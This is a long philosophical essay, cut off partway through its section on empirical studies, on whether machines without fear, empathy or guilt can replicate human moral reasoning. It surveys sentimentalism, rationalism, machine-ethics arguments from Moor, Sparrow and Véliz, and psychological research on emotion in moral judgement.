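# Can machines replicate human moral reasoning without fear, empathy or guilt?

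## What it would mean to replicate moral reasoning

People judge right and wrong partly through emotions such as fear, empathy and guilt. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists still disagree about whether a machine without those emotions could reason morally as people do, a debate mostly known as machine ethics. A moral judgement here means a verdict that an act, person or outcome is right or wrong, good or bad. Moral reasoning is how someone reaches such a verdict, checks it against their other commitments and sometimes revises it.

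Suppose a hospital carer on a night shift knows from a patient's scan that her cancer has returned. The patient is frightened, cannot sleep, and asks whether the results are in. No doctor will come before nine. The carer could tell her everything now, or he could say there is no news. He could also say that the results are in, the doctor will explain them in the morning, and he will sit with her for a while. Suppose also that the people whose judgement the ward trusts would choose the last option.

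Whether a machine could replicate what the carer does depends on what it has to replicate. It might only have to give the same *verdict*, in which case a machine that takes in the facts and recommends the honest postponement has succeeded, whatever went on inside it. It might have to use the same *process*. The carer hears the fear in the patient's voice, feels some of it himself, is tempted to say something soothing and false, remembers how another patient reacted when she found out she had been misled, and thinks again. Or it might have to be a moral *agent*, a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. The carer sits down by the bed because the patient is frightened, and if he has misjudged the situation, she can reproach him in the morning and he can apologise.

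Verdict, process and agency are easy to separate. A long enough table of ward situations and the right answer to each would give good verdicts without any reasoning. A program that faithfully imitated human deliberation, including its haste and favouritism, would reproduce the process but often reach a bad verdict. A carer who blurts out the scan result and walks off has reached the wrong verdict, but people blame him because he is still an agent.

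The obvious tests do not always separate these targets. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor proposed assessing a robot's ethical competence much as we assess a person's, by comparing its decisions with those of humans or by asking it to justify them. He thought the justifications were more credible evidence because humans often disagree about the decisions. Comparing decisions measures verdicts, while asking for justifications seems closer to measuring process, but both people and machines can give a persuasive reason that played no part in how they reached the answer.

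### The parts of an emotion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) lists the components of fear in a hiker who suddenly meets a grizzly bear. The hiker appraises the bear as dangerous, their heart rate and blood pressure rise, their eyes widen and jaw drops, their attention fixes on the bear, and they have an unpleasant feeling and an urge to run. Theorists mostly accept a list like this but disagree about which components make the state an emotion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three main camps, which hold that an emotion is essentially a feeling, an evaluation of the situation, or a motivation to act.

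Whether a machine can have fear depends on which part of the emotion is essential. If the feeling is essential, a machine with no conscious experience has no fear, however it behaves. William James's version of the feeling theory is stricter, since it identifies an emotion with the awareness of changes in one's own body. If the appraisal or the urge is essential, a machine with an internal state that registers danger and redirects its behaviour has at least something like fear. Such a state is a functional emotion, meaning that it plays the causal role of an emotion whether or not the machine feels anything.

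In *Moral Emotions and Moral Behavior* (2007), Tangney, Stuewig and Mashek describe moral emotions as influencing the link between a person's moral standards and their conduct. That link can fail, since plenty of people know the standard and ignore it. In *The Moral Emotions* (2003), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt observed that people spend a considerable part of their emotional lives reacting to events that do not directly affect them.

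Fear seldom appears on lists of the moral emotions. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, describe it as the state that goes with anticipating harm, so it can restrain a person before they act. Fear may also matter to how a conscience forms. *Psychopathic Traits in Childhood* reports developmental models that link a fearless temperament in children with problems developing a conscience.

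In everyday speech, "empathy" refers to two abilities. Affective empathy is feeling something of what another person feels, while cognitive empathy is knowing what they feel, without necessarily sharing it. The carer has both. Cardinale and Marsh recount a prison interview with a sex offender who had at most cognitive empathy. He recognised that his victims were frightened but said he did not really understand it, because he had been frightened himself and had not found it unpleasant. The distinction matters for machines because cognitive empathy seems easier to give them. Moor accepted that robots without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs. He suggested compensating with a theory, or database, of those needs and the behaviour that signals them, which would let robots learn about emotions by inference.

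Guilt is the painful sense of having done wrong, felt after an act or in anticipation of it. *The Role of Guilt and Empathy on Prosocial Behavior* notes that it can follow an unintended injury as well as an intended one. Psychologists distinguish it from shame, in which a person condemns their whole self rather than one specific act. According to *Attachment and the Development of Moral Emotions in Children and Adolescents*, guilt moves people to apologise and put things right, while shame makes them defensive and avoidant. The contrast is probably less sharp than that, since *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective* cites research in which shame also motivated reparations. Still, if the carer lies to the patient and is then troubled until he goes back and tells her the truth, we would usually call his motive guilt.

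### Theories of moral judgement

Philosophers disagree about whether emotions are part of moral judgement or merely accompany it. Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgements consist in emotions or depend on them. David Hume, its most famous forerunner, wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Rationalism, in ethics, is the view that moral judgements can be reached by reason alone. Immanuel Kant, the standard example, held that morality requires people to act on rational principles and not on inclinations, among which he included the emotions.

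Psychologists use "rationalism" a little differently from philosophers. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt applies it to theories on which people reach moral judgements mainly by reasoning and reflection, with emotions such as sympathy sometimes serving as inputs. This is a claim about how people actually judge, while the philosopher's rationalism is a claim about what reason could do on its own. Someone could consistently hold either claim without the other.

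A separate disagreement concerns what makes an act right:

- Consequentialism is the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes. Many versions give each outcome a utility, a number standing for how good it is for those it affects.
- Duty-based theories, which philosophers also call deontological, hold that some acts are required or forbidden even when breaking the rule would lead to a better result.
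- Virtue theories begin with the character of a good person. On the Aristotelian view that Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions, Reflection and Moral Agency*, sets out, acting well includes perceiving what matters in a situation and feeling anger, compassion or regret when the situation merits it.

At the bedside, a consequentialist would ask how the patient's night and the following weeks would go under each option. A duty theorist would ask whether a comforting lie is ever permissible, and perhaps whether the carer is entitled to disclose the result. A virtue theorist would ask what an honest and kind person would notice and do. All three might settle on the honest postponement, but only the virtue theorist would count what the carer feels as part of acting well.

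Researchers often use two invented dilemmas to compare moral theories or people. In the trolley case, as described in *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and the driver can steer it onto a branch line where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, a bystander can save the five only by pushing a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both cases trade one life for five, so a consequentialist who counts only deaths must treat them alike. A duty theorist can allow the steering but forbid the push, on the ground that the push uses the stranger's body as a means.

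A person's verdict on these dilemmas also reveals little about how they reached it, because people can give the same answer on a questionnaire for different reasons. Cardinale and Marsh point out that a person who condemns the push may be responding to the distress the victim would suffer, or may simply know that there are rules against deliberately causing physical harm.

### Kinds of moral machine

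Moor sorted machines into four kinds, and most later writing borrows his terms. An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose operation has good or bad effects on people. His examples include a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that reduced the demand for child riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right sum, as honesty requires, without containing any representation of honesty, and an aircraft system that warns the pilot of approaching ground.

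An *explicit ethical agent* identifies ethically relevant information in a range of situations, applies general principles to it, and works out a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan give the deliberately crude example of a self-driving car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewer, on the principle that it is right to maximise total happiness. They also distinguish explicit agents that work in one domain, such as medical advice, from general-purpose ones that could handle nearly any moral situation. Only the first kind seemed feasible to them when they wrote.

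A *full ethical agent* is an explicit ethical agent that also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor advised engineers to try to build explicit agents, not full ones.

Moor's classification does not match the distinction between verdict, process and agency neatly. He wrote that explicit agents act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it, which seems to meet half of what agency requires but leaves out responsibility. He suggested that people could hold such a robot causally responsible and then repair or reprogram it, which is how people treat a faulty machine. Other researchers set a lower standard. The abstract of *Artificial morality* (2005), by Allen, Smit and Wallach, gives the field's aim as designing agents that act "as if" they were moral agents. Wallach and Allen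 later used a notion of functional morality, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Machines* explains as monitoring and regulating one's behaviour in light of the harms it may cause or the duties it may neglect. The reviewer approved of a criterion that does not require full conscious agency.

There are two basic ways to build moral reasoning into a machine. Top-down design programs moral principles into it. In Formosa and Ryan's account, this might mean calculating expected utility. The program multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the products, and selects the act with the highest total. Or it might mean a Kantian check on whether everyone could follow the act's guiding principle without contradiction. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples. Engineers train a neural network on many situations that experts or members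 of the public have labelled as ethical or unethical, until it labels new ones in the same way. Hybrid design combines the two approaches. Ronald Arkin's design for autonomous weapons, for example, holds the robot to the rules of war and includes a module that can tighten those constraints based on the results of the robot's actions.

Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, came after most of this literature. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, cut into short pieces, to predict the next piece. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly. It writes by predicting one piece, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Developers then usually train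 it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds as an assistant. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Nobody has to program a moral theory into such a system. Its moral answers come largely from patterns in what people have written and from the preferences of those who rated it, so it is mainly a bottom-up machine, though some developers add written principles later in training. In 2009 Moor called computers' lack of common-sense knowledge probably the most serious objection to robot ethics. That objection is now weaker, because the training text contains a great deal of this knowledge. The text also contains many descriptions of fear, pity and remorse, but knowing how the model was trained does not settle whether anything inside it plays the part of those emotions.

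### Two doubts, and why consequentialism might change the answer

One reason to doubt that machines can replicate moral reasoning is that they lack emotions. If moral judgement consists in emotion or requires it, an unfeeling machine could at best copy the verdicts of beings that feel. In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, Moor (2006) lists the bluntest form of this view as a possible position, that ethics is simply emotional expression and machines cannot have emotions.

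The other doubt is that moral problems are too varied for algorithms. An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions, and on this view no finite list of rules gives the right moral verdict in every case. Philosophers call this claim uncodifiability. It directly concerns whether a machine can reach the right verdicts, whereas the doubt about emotion mainly concerns process and agency. The two doubts are independent, because a machine with real feelings might still have no adequate procedure for deciding, and an adequate procedure, if there is one, might work without feelings.

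Consequentialism could change the answer to both, because it changes what there is to replicate. If the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes, then the carer's sympathy affects whether his choice is right only through what it leads to, and a machine that brought about the same results would have acted just as rightly. The machine would need a single instruction, to find the option with the best outcome, instead of an endless list of rules. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* describes a robot with a "consequence engine", a simulation in which it estimates the results of its possible actions, and remarks that it is much harder to see how to build a robot based on duty or virtue. Della Foresta (2020) argues that consequentialism is the most plausible basis for a machine ethic.

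Following the single instruction, however, requires forecasting each option's outcomes and having some measure of their value, so that the patient's night of dread can be compared with a night of false reassurance on the same scale. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Colin Allen, a philosopher who helped found machine ethics, said that there is not enough time in the world to compute all of the consequences. He regarded embodied dispositions as an essential part of moral agency because people make most decisions with little time and information.

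## Philosophical arguments that moral judgement requires emotion

Most philosophers who argue that moral judgement requires emotion accept that a machine could recommend the honest postponement. They deny that the recommendation would be a moral judgement, or that the machine would be a moral agent in making it. They also assume that machines have no emotions or feelings, which some other philosophers now dispute.

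### Moral judgement as a sentiment

Hume gave the sentimentalist argument its classic form in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He asked the reader to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact that makes it vicious. The reader will find motives, actions and a death, but no vice, until they notice their own feeling of disapproval. Morality, he concluded, is "more properly felt than judg'd of". Applied to machines, the argument runs:

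1. To judge an act wrong is, at least in part, to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it.
2. A machine has no sentiments.
3. So a machine that calls an act wrong is not judging it wrong. It only produces the words that someone who did judge it wrong would use.

On this view, a machine without emotions cannot replicate the process of human moral reasoning, because feeling is part of judging, not a by-product of it. Such a machine also cannot replicate moral agency, because it cannot act on a judgement that something is wrong if it never makes one. It could still replicate human verdicts, if a verdict is just an answer that people can compare with their own.

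The first premise looks too strong. A historian who calls an ancient massacre wrong may feel nothing while writing it. A sentimentalist can answer that she still has a standing tendency to disapprove, which would produce the feeling if she dwelt on the victims. That seems a fair answer, but it makes it less clear that machines are excluded. An unfeeling machine cannot have this tendency if it is a tendency to feel, but it might if it is a tendency to condemn such acts, avoid them and try to stop them.

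A milder version of the argument, from the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, is that nobody can fully grasp the concept *morally wrong* without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind person with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw, but she would miss the connections between colours and moods, which depend on how the colours look. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that she does have the concept *red*, even though she lacks part of it, because nobody has the whole of any concept, and that she can still learn that blue calms people and why. Semler seems right about the blind person, but it is less clear that wrongness is like redness, because a sentimentalist thinks the emotional part of the concept *morally wrong* is the central part.

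Rationalists reject the first premise, and their best-known evidence comes from autism. Kennett (2002), in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, began with the common explanation that psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy. Researchers had also described a lack of empathy as a critical impairment in autism, yet autistic people did not seem to be amoral in the same way. Kennett argued that the moral thinking of high-functioning autistic people supports a Kantian account of moral agency over a Humean one. On the Kantian account, a concern to do what there is reason to do can take the place of empathy.

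Kennett's argument depends on autistic people lacking the kind of empathy that matters, which several writers dispute. Elisa Aaltola, whose view Semler discusses, uses the distinction between affective and cognitive empathy. On the account she follows, autistic people have plenty of affective empathy but trouble with the cognitive kind, while the reverse is true of psychopaths. She concludes that moral agency needs affective empathy, which would turn Kennett's example into evidence for the sentimentalist. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) also disputes the claim that autistic people lack moral empathy, and adds that non-autistic people have a limited ability to empathise with autistic people. Semler does not think Aaltola's conclusion follows, because psychopaths might understand morality and ignore it, which would make them moral agents, though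 bad ones, or some other deficit might explain their failings.

Even if Kennett is right about empathy, the autistic person in her example who reasons carefully about duty has also been frightened, hurt and sorry. The example would therefore show that a being with other emotions can make moral judgements without empathy, but not that a machine could make them without any emotions.

Rationalists can add that people confuse two things they want from each other, moral judgement and affection. *Compassionate and cognitively diverse* defends the view that feelings are not strictly necessary for virtue as Kant understood it, and recalls an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker. A friend visits you in hospital and says that they didn't feel like coming but thought it was the right thing to do. Most people would be disappointed, even though the friend judged correctly and acted on that judgement.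 They would miss the friend's affection, but we can want affection from a friend without thinking that it is part of moral judgement.

### Remorse and moral authority

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita and begins with the story of Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will most likely die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will most likely live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. His father is a utilitarian philosopher, though he often put his own family first. Adam cannot decide, so he installs an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that reproduces the advice of an expert panel with great accuracy. He follows its advice and sleeps easily.

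Sparrow expects readers to find Adam foolish and shallow. He contrasts him with Brian, who uses an app to work out the compound interest on a mortgage, and with Charles, who lets a mechanic diagnose a noise in his car. Nobody thinks less of Brian or Charles. If the advice is wrong, they can console themselves that they made a sensible choice on the information they had. Adam has no such consolation, because any remorse he feels later will be about what *he* decided. The argument can be put in four steps:

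1. A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, who cannot hand over responsibility for it and may feel remorse about how they resolved it.
2. A being can face a dilemma in this sense, or speak about one with authority, only if we can make sense of its feeling remorse.
3. We cannot make sense of this in a machine, which has no life for guilt to blight and no face or body in which remorse could show.
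4. So machines do not face moral dilemmas, and they have no moral authority.

Sparrow's argument is about agency. In the story, the app agrees with the experts almost perfectly, but Sparrow still thinks something is missing. He observes that the same sentence can be profound when a moral exemplar says it and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. In his view, people pay attention to someone whose life shows that they know what they are talking about, while a machine can advise only in the way a book can.

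He also concludes that no collection of moral texts could teach a machine to be ethical, because the value of moral advice depends on who gives it. This step is weaker, since a machine could learn from such texts what wise people tend to recommend, even if it lacked their standing to recommend it.

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story by making the adviser Hal, an AI that has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Time is running out, and Adam has considered tossing a coin. He knows his father better than anyone else does, and since Hal knows him just as well, he asks Hal, accepting that he remains responsible. This Adam does not seem shallow. If so, the problem in the original story was how Adam used the advice, not that it came from a machine. But Hal is only working out what Adam's own values imply, and Gogoshin grants that this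 does not make it an ethical expert.

Gogoshin accepts that people need remorse. Imagined guilt affects what we choose, remorse punishes and reforms us when we choose badly, and we trust people's good will when we can see that they are capable of remorse. This doesn't show that a machine would need remorse too. Perhaps a being could detect moral significance and be moved by it without being able to feel or express remorse. Most human wrongdoing comes from weakness of will, selfishness and inattention, and Gogoshin suspects that a machine would follow its own advice more easily than a person does.

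The suggestion is tentative ("perhaps") and comes with no explanation of what being moved would involve. It is strongest against the idea that remorse matters because it corrects behaviour, since other mechanisms could do that. But suppose the carer lies to the patient and she finds out. She wants him not to lie to her again, but also to be sorry. A machine that adjusted its settings and never lied to a patient again would meet only the first demand.

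Sparrow's third step has its own weakness. He allows that we might be justified in attributing remorse to a machine if its bodily expressions and its place in our daily lives gave it the moral reality of a person, but he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine. If anything capable of remorse stops counting as a machine, the conclusion that machines cannot be moral depends partly on what we call a machine.

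### Acting for the right reasons

In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that decisions about killing should be made for the right reasons. To act for a reason, they say, an agent must take some consideration as a reason, which requires beliefs and desires, or at least some way of holding the consideration in mind. They argue that machines have no such attitudes, so even a weapon that never picks the wrong target cannot act for the right reasons.

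They support the first premise with two imagined soldiers. One is a racist who fights in a just war because it gives him the chance to kill people he hates. The other is a sociopath who is indifferent to the harm he does. Either might strictly follow the laws of war, but most people would be uneasy about sending them to fight. They think the machine resembles the sociopath, but allow that this objection could be outweighed if the machine made far fewer mistakes.

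The argument concerns the machine's agency, not its verdicts or conduct. Human beings ought to be able to meet the standard it sets, so it is worth testing on people who do the right thing from habit. Suppose the carer has worked nights for twenty years. He sits down beside frightened patients without thinking about it, much as an experienced driver brakes, and on most nights he feels nothing in particular. If acting for the right reasons required conscious deliberation or a pang of sympathy each time, he would fail the test, and so would most decent people for most of the day.

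We would normally say that he sits down because the patient is frightened. One ground for saying so is that his habit responds to the reason, since he would leave if she wanted to be alone. Semler calls this regulative control, meaning that the agent would act differently if different reasons were salient. A machine could have regulative control, which also weakens the comparison with the sociopath, who is disturbing because the harm makes no difference to him and only the rules hold him back. Whether a machine is like the sociopath in this respect depends on how its designers built it.

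The other ground is that the carer formed his habit because at some point he thought frightened people should not be left alone, while a machine's tendencies come from its designers and training. But people also get many of their values from outside themselves. Gogoshin points out that the usual test of whether someone's values are their own is whether they act on values they endorse on reflection, and that this test does not specify where the values must come from.

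So the argument depends mainly on the claim that machines lack beliefs and desires. Semler replies that the leading theories of belief do not require feeling. Believing that Switzerland is a country involves no feeling, though it may lead someone to pack a passport. On a popular account, a desire is whatever state combines with belief to produce action. If an agent believed it was right to help a stranger, wanted to do what was right and therefore helped, it would be acting for a moral reason, whether or not it was conscious. Purves and his co-authors would deny that a machine literally wants anything. The disagreement is therefore about what a desire is, and their examples of bad soldiers do not help to settle it.

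### Moral zombies

A zombie, in the philosophy of mind, is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person with no conscious experience. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines a moral version. It gives to charity, protects vulnerable people, and insults and betrays others just as people do, but it never feels pain, pleasure, empathy or guilt. She regards algorithms as partial real-life cases, since they already make some of the decisions people used to make. Her argument is roughly this:

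1. To act for moral reasons, an agent must understand what it is to harm or benefit someone.
2. Nobody can understand this without having felt pleasure and pain.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons, and are not moral agents.

The second premise does not require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. But if a person asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and it moves, Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to that reason. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping has no idea what aching arms are like, and is following an instruction. In an AI without feelings, "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

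Her argument is mainly about moral agency, but she also discusses how people reason morally. When people consider doing something, she writes, they imagine the results, and may flinch at the thought of an injury because they remember what pain is like. She also rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents, because she thinks nothing without sentience could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately.

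Semler answers the second premise by distinguishing two concepts of pain. One comes from having been in pain, and the other is the concept people use to think about somebody else's pain. A being without feelings could have the second concept. It could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. Semler also borrows an account of moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. On this account, moral understanding consists of abilities such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case, and none of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

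Véliz could say that the list leaves out the important item, because a being that has never been hurt may know that causing pain is bad without knowing why. Such a being plausibly lacks something, but her conclusion requires that what it lacks is essential to acting for moral reasons. The foot example does not quite show that. The zombie moved because the other person was in pain, and would have stayed put if she had said she didn't mind.

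Her account of motivation also needs more support. Véliz calls her view Humean, after Hume's claim that beliefs alone do not move people to act and that passions are needed. Yet the functional account of desire that Semler relies on is also known as Humean. It holds that belief motivates only together with desire, but does not require the desire to be felt. To exclude machines, Véliz needs the further claim that an agent must *feel* the pull of a reason. Semler accepts that people often do, but thinks the feeling is not necessary, since people also make moral decisions without it, and sometimes against it.

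Another reply doubts that we could judge moral agency by inner feeling. Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2009, in a passage quoted in Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), that in real life people hold each other responsible based on how others appear to them. They do not first examine anyone's mind, and could not. Gudmunsen develops this into what the thesis calls the epistemic challenge. If we do not know whether others are conscious, our judgements about who is a moral agent cannot depend on their being conscious, so consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency.

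One objection is that we know other people are conscious, because they are built like us and behave like us. Gudmunsen accepts this and limits the argument to non-humans, where we have no such knowledge and where a condition we can only check in humans would be unfairly human-centred. In one example, *Star Trek* viewers assume that the alien Worf can deserve blame, but it took an episode to establish that the android Data can. Gudmunsen suggests that Worf seems conscious to viewers because he is played by a human in facial prosthetics, but a human also plays Data, so that can't be the whole explanation.

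A more serious difficulty is that a fact can matter even if nobody can check it. Water was H₂O before anyone could test for it. Gudmunsen responds by imagining an Earth where half the watery liquid is H₂O, half is another compound, and nobody can ever tell them apart. The word "water" there would refer to both. This may be right about a difference that can never be detected, but it is a large assumption that machine consciousness is like that. If Véliz is correct that understanding harm requires feeling, our inability to detect feeling would only mean that we did not know which machines understood harm.

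Véliz has a practical reason for refusing to call algorithms moral agents even if they behaved like them. People would blame the algorithm instead of those who designed, commissioned and deployed it, and locking a robot in a cell would not punish anything. This is a strong argument about whom to hold responsible, but it does not show that no machine could be a moral agent. Her opponents are not proposing to hold present systems responsible. Semler defends only the possibility of artificial moral agents, and Gudmunsen thinks that none exists yet, because no existing artificial agent is both autonomous and adequately responsive to moral reasons.

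### Whether machines could have emotions

Many people would argue that machines have no emotions because emotions involve feelings and machines cannot feel. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, calls this the naive argument and disputes the claim that emotions involve feelings, using anger as his example. Through meditation or breathing exercises, a person can slow their heart, relax their muscles and lose the heated feeling while still believing that someone wronged them. Vaidya thinks such a person is still angry. If so, neither the feeling nor the bodily arousal is essential to anger, and what remains is a judgement. In the account he quotes from Martha Nussbaum, the angry person judges that someone has willingly done significant damage to them or to someone close to them, and that it would be right to punish the wrongdoer.

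A machine that could judge that it, or someone close to it, had been wronged could then be angry. Vaidya thinks that a machine with general intelligence would have access consciousness, which means that information is available to it for reasoning, speech and the control of action, whether or not it feels anything. To the objection that machines do not really judge, he replies that judging does not require a grasp of what truth is, because otherwise young children and animals could not do it. He says that a self-driving car makes a "judgement", in inverted commas, when it decides whether to brake. Judging that someone has been wronged requires a good deal more than that.

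He does not extend the claim to every emotion. He thinks rage needs a feeling, and that sympathy, empathy and compassion are essentially feelings. So even on his view, a machine without feelings could not have affective empathy. Guilt seems more likely to be possible without feeling, though he does not discuss it. It might consist in judging that one has done wrong, that the harm was serious, and that one ought to make amends.

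Fear is a harder case for the view that emotions are judgements. Vaidya considers someone who is afraid of falling from a bridge that she has good reason to believe is safe. If fear were a judgement of danger, she would be contradicting herself. He answers that she has a fear-like feeling but not the emotion of fear. Many readers will find this hard to accept, because a person clinging to the rail of a safe bridge seems to be a very clear case of fear.

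A feeling theorist would also say that once the heat and tension of anger have completely gone, only the belief that someone wronged me remains. People hold beliefs like that for years about things they are no longer angry about. William James argued that if we imagine a strong emotion and then take away all the feelings of its bodily symptoms, only a cold intellectual perception is left. Vaidya's example assumes that the calm person is still angry, which James would deny.

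Vaidya considers a related objection, that the anger itself changes as the person calms down. He replies that this would create a new kind of anger with each drop in heart rate, even when the person noticed no difference. This reply works against the view that each kind of anger is tied to an exact bodily state, but not against the simpler view that anger requires *some* angry feeling. He responds to the simpler view by accepting that anger with no feeling at all is possible, and presents this as a merit of his account. He also concedes that anyone who holds that all emotions are essentially feelings can reject his argument.

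Functional emotions are a third option, and researchers have looked for them inside language models. Vaidya's own account, even if correct, would help a machine less than it seems to. If anger is the judgement that someone has wronged me, a being must be able to judge that something is wrong before it can be angry. Hume's argument requires the sentiment to produce the judgement, so a sentimentalist would not accept that this kind of anger supplies what machines lack. It would not satisfy Véliz either, because a judgement without feeling gives no idea of what pain is like. It might better answer Purves and his co-authors, who object that machines lack the attitudes needed to take something as a reason. A judgement that someone has been wronged would be a good candidate for such an attitude if it led the machine to act.

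## Studies of emotion in human moral judgement

Hume thought that anyone who examined their own judgement of a murder would find a feeling of disapproval. Psychologists have tested the link between feeling and judging by studying people with unusually weak emotions and by stirring up emotions in people with a normal range. People might need emotion to judge that something is wrong, to care that it is wrong, or to act on the judgement. A carer who lies to his patient might not see that the lie is wrong, might see it and not care, or might care a good deal and lie anyway because the truth is awkward.

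Researchers have often measured one aspect of morality and drawn conclusions about another. Malle and Robbins, in *Modern Moral Psychology*, warn that the processes behind moral behaviour differ from those behind judging other people's behaviour, so a finding about one need not apply to the other.

### Two models of how people judge

Half a century ago, psychologists mostly described moral judgement as mature, deliberate reasoning. Malle and Robbins describe a revolution in which Haidt, Greene and others put intuition and emotion first, followed by a partial return to reasoning over the past decade.

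In Haidt's social intuitionist model, a moral judgement usually begins as an intuition, a verdict that comes to mind with a feeling of good or bad, without the person being aware of having reasoned their way to it. Reasoning comes later and mostly serves to justify the verdict to other people. The model is social because those justifications can trigger new intuitions in the listener, which is how Haidt thinks people usually change each other's minds. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and tell nobody. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention inbreeding or emotional damage, notice that the story rules out both, and still say it was wrong, while admitting they can't explain why.

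This is evidence about the order of events more than about emotion. An experienced chess player also sees at a glance that a move is bad and has to search for the reason, but that doesn't show that chess judgements depend on disgust. In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine replied to Haidt that an automatic judgement may reflect conclusions a person reasoned their way to long ago, and that reasoning can interrupt an automatic judgement as it forms. The carer's habit of sitting down beside frightened patients may have begun with such reasoning.

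Joshua Greene's dual-process theory leaves more room for reasoning. It began with a puzzle about the trolley cases. Most people would steer the trolley into one worker to save five, but would not push a stranger off a footbridge for the same result. The principle that it is wrong to use a person as a means does not explain this difference, because most people still approve of steering when the branch line loops back to the main track and only the one worker's body would stop the trolley from reaching the five. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene (2001) proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes more emotion than the thought of throwing a switch.

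Greene and his co-authors ran two experiments, each with nine students who judged 60 dilemmas while lying in a brain scanner. They classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group, and the injury would not come from deflecting an existing threat onto them. Pushing the stranger and taking one person's organs to save five others were personal, while steering the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet were impersonal. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that earlier researchers had associated with emotion, and less in regions associated with working memory. In the second experiment, students also took longer to approve of a personal violation than to reject one. Greene had predicted this delay because he thought anyone who approved would first have to overcome an emotional reaction.

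*The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, 2004) developed these results into a theory of two processes that sometimes compete. A fast emotional process tends to reject acts like the push, while a slower, controlled process tends to favour the utilitarian option, the one that produces the most total welfare. If the theory is right, a machine without emotions could still make judgements, but it would have only the slower process and would often favour the push.

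The evidence for two separate processes has not held up well. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the 2001 scans compared kinds of dilemma, not kinds of answer, so they did not show that approving and refusing come from different parts of the brain. The predicted pattern in reaction times depended on a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved of the act, and it disappeared when McGuire and colleagues removed them in 2009.

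Other experimenters have looked for evidence that the slow process corrects the fast one. Bago and De Neys asked people for an immediate answer and then for a considered one. In about 74% of cases both answers were utilitarian, and in only about 11% did people change from a non-utilitarian answer to a utilitarian one. In Greene's own later experiment, a distracting task slowed utilitarian answers without making them less common. In a study of more than 1,400 people that Quinlan and Cohen describe, neither distraction nor time pressure changed how often people chose to sacrifice one person for several.

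Greene cautioned in 2001 that he had found a correlation and was not claiming that emotion alone determined these judgements. His results suggest that some dilemmas engage people's emotions more than others, but they don't show how people would judge those dilemmas without the emotions.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

A more direct test is to study people who have lost some of their emotions. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain that people need for normal social emotions. All six had suffered the damage as adults, from a burst aneurysm or surgery to remove a tumour. Their general intelligence was mostly intact, but their skin did not show the usual electrical response to disturbing pictures. A neuropsychologist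 who did not know the hypothesis used interviews and relatives' reports to rate their empathy, embarrassment and guilt in daily life. Five of the six had severe impairments in all three.

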